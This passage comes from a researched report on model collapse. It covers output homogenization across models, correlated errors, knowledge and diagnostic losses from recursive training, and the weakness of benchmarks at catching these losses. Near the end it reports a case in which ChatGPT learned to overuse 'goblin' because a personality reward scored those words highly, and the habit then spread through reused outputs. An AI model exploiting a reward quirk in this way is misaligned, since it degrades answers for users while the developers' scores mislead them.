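The typicality argument explains only part of the loss of diversity that Zhang and colleagues measured. When the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, another open model, continued poems, its semantic diversity fell from 45.4 percent before post-training to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO. The larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had learned from any preferences.

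They then tried a different prompt, asking for five answers and the probability of each. Diversity after DPO rose to about 30 percent, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level. When the team asked for US states in the ordinary way, models kept repeating California, Texas and a few others. With the new prompt, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the states were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus.

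This is useful evidence about the cause, because a prompt can bring back an answer that a model has learned but rarely gives, but not a word such as "spelk" if recursive training removed it from all the model's training data. Much of the variety missing from these models' usual answers was still in the models, as one would expect if post-training had suppressed it. Asking for probabilities may not always be necessary. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes requested five at a time scored 2.93, and adding probabilities raised this only to 3.01.

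### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extended the comparison to many models. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

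Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination with synthetic data as possibilities.

Models can converge without being trained on each other's outputs. In the example of the three metaphors for time, two companies might train separate models on similar human text and get base models that use the metaphors in the same proportions. A random answer from one model would then match a random answer from the other 38 percent of the time. If each company tuned its model with an exponent of 2, the answers would match 50 percent of the time, and with an exponent of 5, 85 percent. The tuning moves each model toward the most common answer in its own training data, which is the same for both.

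*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much convergence the similarity scores show. Jiang's team had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But any two relevant answers to one question share a topic and some vocabulary. When Schaeffer's team paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent in one of the original tests. The convergence is therefore real but smaller than the first comparison suggested.

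Schaeffer's team also collected new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5 percent of 750 answers. The other answers compared it to things such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, but many of these answers listed several metaphors. Among answers that settled on one, the effective number of different metaphors was only 1.86. Of the 12 topics the team tried, time was among those with the least varied answers.

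Average similarity between outputs from the same model was 0.805 across all 12 topics, close to what Jiang's team had reported for earlier models. If recursive training on web text were quickly making chatbots more uniform, newer models should score higher. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different prompts and companies may have worked to make their models more varied, but it gives no sign of a rapid loss of variety.

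Nobody knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that uses it often may be copying people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### How the causes reinforce each other

Post-training narrows an assistant's answers, people publish those answers, and the next base model learns from them before going through post-training itself. Suppose that people always use the three metaphors in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 percent, that a quarter of each new base model's text comes from the previous assistant, and that post-training applies an exponent of 2. The first assistant compares time to a river in 66 percent of its answers and the second in 72 percent, and the figure settles at about 76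 percent. Of the 26-point rise above the human level, 16 points come from post-training alone and 10 from the loop. In this example, where every generation includes new human text, recursion adds to the narrowing but contributes less than post-training.

The narrowness of an assistant's output can also make it poor training material. Zhang's team had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition math questions, then had another model solve them and fine-tuned three small models on the results. The small models averaged 32.8 percent on three math tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6 percent after training on questions from ordinary prompts, but rose to 37.5 percent with questions from the most effective version of the more varied prompting.

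The example of the three metaphors assumes that human text stays the same, but what people write with AI assistants may become more alike too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes two experiments on this. Doshi and Hauser found that help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Padmakumar and He found that essays written with InstructGPT, an early tuned model from OpenAI, had less varied content. Karouzos and colleagues cite a third experiment, in which Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. A person was involved in the writing each time, so a developer might reasonably classify the text as human data.

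Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same influence in published news. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, and compared its endings with the journalists'. In 12-word samples of the English endings, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's text and 16 times in the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

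Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and checked how common they were in later news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was an increase of 15.1 percent. The words became 25.5 percent more common in English and 70.8 percent more common in German, but 33.2 percent less common in Persian. A comparison set of words that the model and the journalists used equally often became 4.5 percent less common.

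The link is only a correlation. The mix of news sites in the collection changed over time, and some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. Models may also have written some of the later articles, so the rise doesn't prove that journalists changed their own style. More frequent use of 20 words also doesn't make a language less varied overall. Juzek also found that the overused words depend on the model. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of English words was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku (a correlation of 0.85) but much less similar to that of Google's Gemini (0.46).

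New human text is one of the main safeguards against recursive narrowing, but only because it differs from what models write. If people adopt assistants' habits, that safeguard weakens. Detectors can be used to remove articles written by a model, but they aren't meant to flag those by a journalist who has picked up the word "emphasize" from one. The web-wide finding that AI-assisted sites are closer in meaning than other sites could reflect either recursive training or people adopting assistants' habits.

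### A comparison that would separate the causes

Separating the causes would require at least four models. Researchers would pretrain one base model on text from before 2022 and another on the same amount of recent web text, including any written by models, then give a copy of each the same post-training. The difference between the two base models would show the effect of scraped model text, and the difference between each base model and its tuned copy would show the effect of post-training. If the tuned copies differed by more than the base models did, the causes would be reinforcing each other. Recent text also covers new events and subjects, so a cleaner design would mix known amounts of model text into the older collection.

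Since post-training often uses model output too, the researchers would also need copies fine-tuned on answers that people wrote. They would have to give all the models the same prompts many times, and compare the results with answers from people who demonstrably didn't use a chatbot.

None of the teams that measured variety has run this experiment. Guo's team repeated the loop without preference tuning, while Karouzos's, Murthy's and Zhang's teams compared stages or versions of models without changing the pretraining data. The easiest missing part to run is probably the human-written control for Olmo 3, because its base model and post-training data are already public. It would show how much of the 62 percent loss at the first stage came from copying two other models and how much would have occurred with human examples. The main difficulty would be finding a comparable set of human answers,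 since the reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples.

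## What users of deployed systems would notice

To a user, the loss of rare content would look like a wrong answer to an unusual question, written as fluently as a correct one. People who speak less common languages or belong to small groups might get worse answers. Several companies' products might also make the same mistake. Researchers have produced some of these failures by retraining models on their own output. Finding them in a deployed product is harder, because the usual tests report averages.

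### Wrong facts in fluent answers

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether a model can lose facts while still writing well. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, already tuned to follow instructions, and 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each. In each generation, the latest model wrote continuations for some of the passages, and the next model trained on these continuations and any remaining real passages. Synthetic text made up 25, 50 or 100 percent of the training set. Each round of training covered half of the data to make the models change gradually.

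Over 15 generations, the researchers tested the models on 500 MMLU questions about world religions, geography, US history, world history and general facts. They describe three stages:

- In "knowledge preservation", the model answers reliably and follows instructions.
- In "knowledge collapse", accuracy falls, but the answers keep the requested format and the model still assigns them high probabilities.
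- In "instruction-following collapse", accuracy drops to 28 percent or less, close to guessing, and the output becomes incoherent.

With 25 percent synthetic text, the second stage began late in the series, and with 50 percent it began around the middle. With 100 percent, it began within the first few generations, and the third stage followed.

One question about a passage on Hernando Cortés asked what the Spanish wanted in the Americas. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with 99.9 percent probability. By the sixth generation with 25 percent synthetic text, the model chose "escaping oppression at home" with 93.6 percent probability and added that the passage explicitly supported this. With 100 percent synthetic text, the tenth generation produced long strings of gibberish. A user would notice the gibberish at once, but would have to know the history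 or reread the passage to catch the wrong answer.

The format of the prompt affected how long accuracy lasted. On US history questions, with half the training text synthetic, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included three solved examples. It lasted until about the seventh generation without examples and the eighth when the prompt asked for a short answer. Solved examples usually help a model, so a user who added them to get a better answer could get a worse one. The order of the three formats is more dependable than the size of the differences, because the paper's reported average accuracies of 41, 58 and 72 percent are all above the 35 percent maximum on its graph of the same experiment.

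Training on Wikipedia text about religion slowed the decline in scores on religion questions from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points per generation. Over 15 generations, that is a drop of less than 1 point instead of about 13. The benefit did not carry over to other subjects, so a developer could protect the subjects it tests while scores on others fall.

The experiment by Keisha and colleagues is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than its name suggests. It had no series trained only on real text, and in a control experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, MMLU scores fell even though people had written all the training text. A model may also answer a question about a passage in the prompt incorrectly because it misread the passage, not because it forgot a fact. The models also lost some fluency, since an automatic classifier rated their longer texts as increasingly garbled in all three series.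 With 100 questions per subject, chance alone would typically move a subject's score by about 5 points. The researchers tested only one small model and left larger ones to future work.

### Missed findings in chest X-rays

Medicine is a demanding test because a rare finding may be the one that matters most to the patient. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive generations of a model to write radiology reports from 9,781 chest X-rays. Each generation started from the same pretrained model and saw the same real images, but every generation after the first learned from reports written by the previous one.

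| Measure | At the start | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct reports, as a share of all reports | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Average length | About 68 words | About 68 words |
| Critical findings detected | 80% | 8% |
| "No acute findings" despite a critical finding | 13.3% | 40.3% |

The share of invented findings stayed at about 20 percent, so the growing danger came from omissions. One of the later reports would be of normal length and contain a familiar reassuring phrase, so a doctor would have to look at the X-ray to find the mistake.

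The paper's figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, conflict. Detection falls from 82 to 30 percent in one analysis, but in another the share of images labeled with pneumothorax rises from 34 to 95 percent, even though about 95 percent of the later reports are also classified as normal. A labeling program that mistook "no pneumothorax" for a finding could explain this. The main result doesn't depend on these figures, because the fall in other findings is large enough to support it.

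Two further experiments showed which content disappears first. When He and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on radiology reports without images, a sample from the fourth generation mentioned no masses, nodules or fractures, though common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. In a series of X-ray image generators, the share of images showing male patients rose from 53 to 70 percent, and the patients' ages clustered around 60.

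The team also asked two physicians to correct 100 discharge summaries. The physicians rewrote 57 percent of the text from a model trained on human summaries and 88 percent of the text from third- and fourth-generation models. Recursive training made the summaries worse, but even the first model's summaries needed heavy editing.

Adding real reports improved average performance but did not preserve variety. When a quarter of each training set was real, GPT-2's perplexity on real clinical text rose from about 5.4 to 8.2 after four generations, compared with 211.5 when none was. The generated reports contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 in the series without real data. A filter that favored unusual real reports and realistic synthetic ones raised the number to 93, still far below the several thousand at the start. A hospital that monitored only perplexity would conclude that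 mixing in real reports had solved most of the problem.

Hospital records are unlikely to deteriorate this fast, because doctors write some reports themselves and correct some of the model-written ones, and old records remain available. The experiment is a better guide to which findings are most at risk than to how soon they would disappear. But model-written text can already enter the records. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 31.5 percent of US non-federal acute care hospitals had put generative AI into clinical use.

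### Languages with little text

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that speakers of a small language could meet the same problems sooner, because there is less human text to dilute what models write. They expect the amount of human text in a language to depend on its speakers' resources, while the amount of generated text may depend more on the number of speakers. Suppose two communities each publish 10 million model-written pages, but one also writes 90 million pages of its own and the other writes 1 million. Models would have written 10 percent of the first community's pages and 91 percent of the second's. If generated text instead grew in proportion to human text, model-written text would make up the same share of both languages.

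There is little direct evidence that smaller languages would fade first. Jarvis and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity on about 15,000 sentences in each of several Latin-alphabet languages and found it lower for English and French than for Indonesian and Albanian. When they added generated sentences, perplexity fell and the languages became harder to tell apart by perplexity. They take this as a sign that smaller languages would fade first, but the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than many languages. The scores also came from a pretrained GPT-2, so the test shows that generated sentences are more predictable, but not that a model retrained on them would get worse at Albanian. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary and object that most experiments on model collapse use simple theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or well-resourced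 languages.

Users normally tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so a small language may still appear in its output even if the model would rarely choose it unprompted. The quality of the text in that language could still decline.

Poor machine translations are already becoming training data for AI models in small languages. *Lost in translation* (Global Voices, 2026), citing an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, describes websites in less widely used languages that are full of translation errors. Some of the people who publish these translations want to help the language but can't judge whether the text is correct. Developers then scrape the pages to improve their models in that language. A speaker might notice unnatural grammar or invented words, but a learner might copy them.

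### The same mistake in several products

A user who doubts an answer can ask another company's chatbot, but a matching answer is weaker evidence than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random wrong answers. Some of this agreement would occur among people too, since question writers choose wrong answers that look plausible. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

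Suppose two chatbots are each right on 40 percent of rare questions, independently of each other. Both are right on 16 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 36 percent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer to about 22 percent of the questions. When they agree, they are right only 43 percent of the time.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected from random rankings. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches, since every employer had the same job description, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

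Models also share errors on obscure subjects. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports 12,000 answers from four families of models to questions about 300 writing systems. All four tended to err in the same direction on the same features. According to the study, a likely source is the web text that the models have in common.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. That figure overstates how alike the models' reasoning is, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters whose estimates varied slightly and independently around 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Averaging the models' forecasts would still remove little of the error, because the shared error stays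 in the average.

Spiro found no clear sign that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's release. But the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

These studies don't show that recursive training caused the shared errors. Spiro lists overlapping training data and similar post-training and architecture as possible causes, which could also lead models to give similar answers to open-ended requests. Training on another company's output could spread a mistake further, but none of these teams tested whether it had.

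### Why average scores miss the loss

Suppose that 2 percent of the questions on a test concern rare cases, and that a model's accuracy on them falls from 80 to 40 percent. Its overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points. On a 1,000-question test with a score near 95 percent, the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 points.

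The fall is about one standard error, so a developer could easily dismiss it as noise. If accuracy on the common questions meanwhile rose from 95.3 to 96.1 percent, the overall score wouldn't fall. But someone with a rare case would get a wrong answer three times in five instead of once in five.

Automated grading can hide more of the loss. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges were. If both models make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. In Keisha and colleagues' all-synthetic series, one automatic correctness score improved near the end because the long strings of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

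Measures of variety can also mislead. When He and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B on notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456. Most of the new words were irrelevant noise, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less common.

### Tests that would reveal it

The most direct remedy is a separate test of rare items. With 50 rare questions for each version of a model, a fall from 80 to 40 percent would be about 4.5 times its standard error. A general test in which 2 percent of the questions are rare would need about 32,000 questions per version to show the fall as clearly. Test writers could rank items by how often they occur in archives that predate ChatGPT, then choose the rare ones. They would also need results from an earlier version of the model, because a low score alone could mean that the model lost the facts or that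 it never learned them.

Results by subgroup would show whether the loss falls on particular patients, languages or professions. A developer who checks 20 subgroups should expect about one to look worse by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so any apparent decline needs a second test with new questions. Subgroup tests also miss declines in groups the developer hasn't defined.

Repeated sampling matters for questions with several good answers. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for possible causes of a symptom, and the chatbot includes a certain rare disease in 5 percent of its answers. The disease has a 92 percent chance of appearing at least once in fifty answers. If model collapse has reduced the 5 percent to 0.5 percent, that chance is 22 percent. A single answer would probably omit the disease in both cases.

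Testers can also compare confidence with accuracy, but they need to do it separately for rare and common questions. Suppose a model is 95 percent confident and 96 percent accurate on common questions, but 90 percent confident and 40 percent accurate on the 2 percent that are rare. Its confidence and accuracy then both average 94.9 percent. The model looks well calibrated overall, but a user with a rare question would get a confident answer that is probably wrong.

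### What rising benchmark scores rule out

Leading models improved greatly while AI-generated text was spreading across the web. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported that the best model scored 8 percent on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. Later models that could use tools scored several times as high.

This rules out recursive training having already caused a general collapse in leading models of the kind seen in the "replace" experiments. It is also evidence against a broad loss of specialized knowledge, since many of the exam's questions require such knowledge. If scraped model text is slowing progress, other improvements have more than made up for it.

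The scores do not rule out smaller losses. Tools can help a model answer a question even if it did not learn the relevant fact in training. That protects users too, but only if the product uses the tools and a reliable source still exists. An exam also covers only what its writers thought to ask, which is unlikely to include words like "spelk" or most questions in small languages. A single score does not show how varied a model's answers are, whether there are gaps between groups, or how well the same model would have done with more human text in its training data.

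Myakala and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy in their fine-tuning test, but this is weaker evidence because their synthetic text had not been through repeated rounds of training.

### Whether anyone has traced a failure to recursive training

No publicly known investigation has traced a deployed model's loss of knowledge, or its worse performance for a particular group, to recursive training. The closest documented case involves a stylistic habit. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin".

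The words "goblin" and "gremlin" then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which models produced the rewarded words, developers reused some of that output for fine-tuning, and later models produced the words more often. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", and that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting.

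In this case, model output fed back into training and probably changed a product that people use. But the reward started the habit, and OpenAI did not report how much of the increase came from reusing the output. The loop also made an unusual word more common instead of removing it. User complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone prompted the first investigation, and no drop in test scores had revealed the problem earlier. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data.

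*KORMo* (2025), which presents an open Korean language model, describes a pretraining run that deteriorated abruptly and did not recover. A single Qwen3 model had written all the Korean text. The developers called the failure model collapse and blamed the data's lack of variety, including the narrow range of prompts. But the synthetic text came from a single round of generation. In Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* article, does not count such one-off use as model collapse.

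Users would find it hard to trace a wrong answer in a finished product to its cause. If a chatbot fails to mention a rare disease, the disease may have been missing from the human data, earlier models may have dropped it, or post-training may have made the model less likely to mention it. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the training data, the base model and earlier versions, which companies rarely share.
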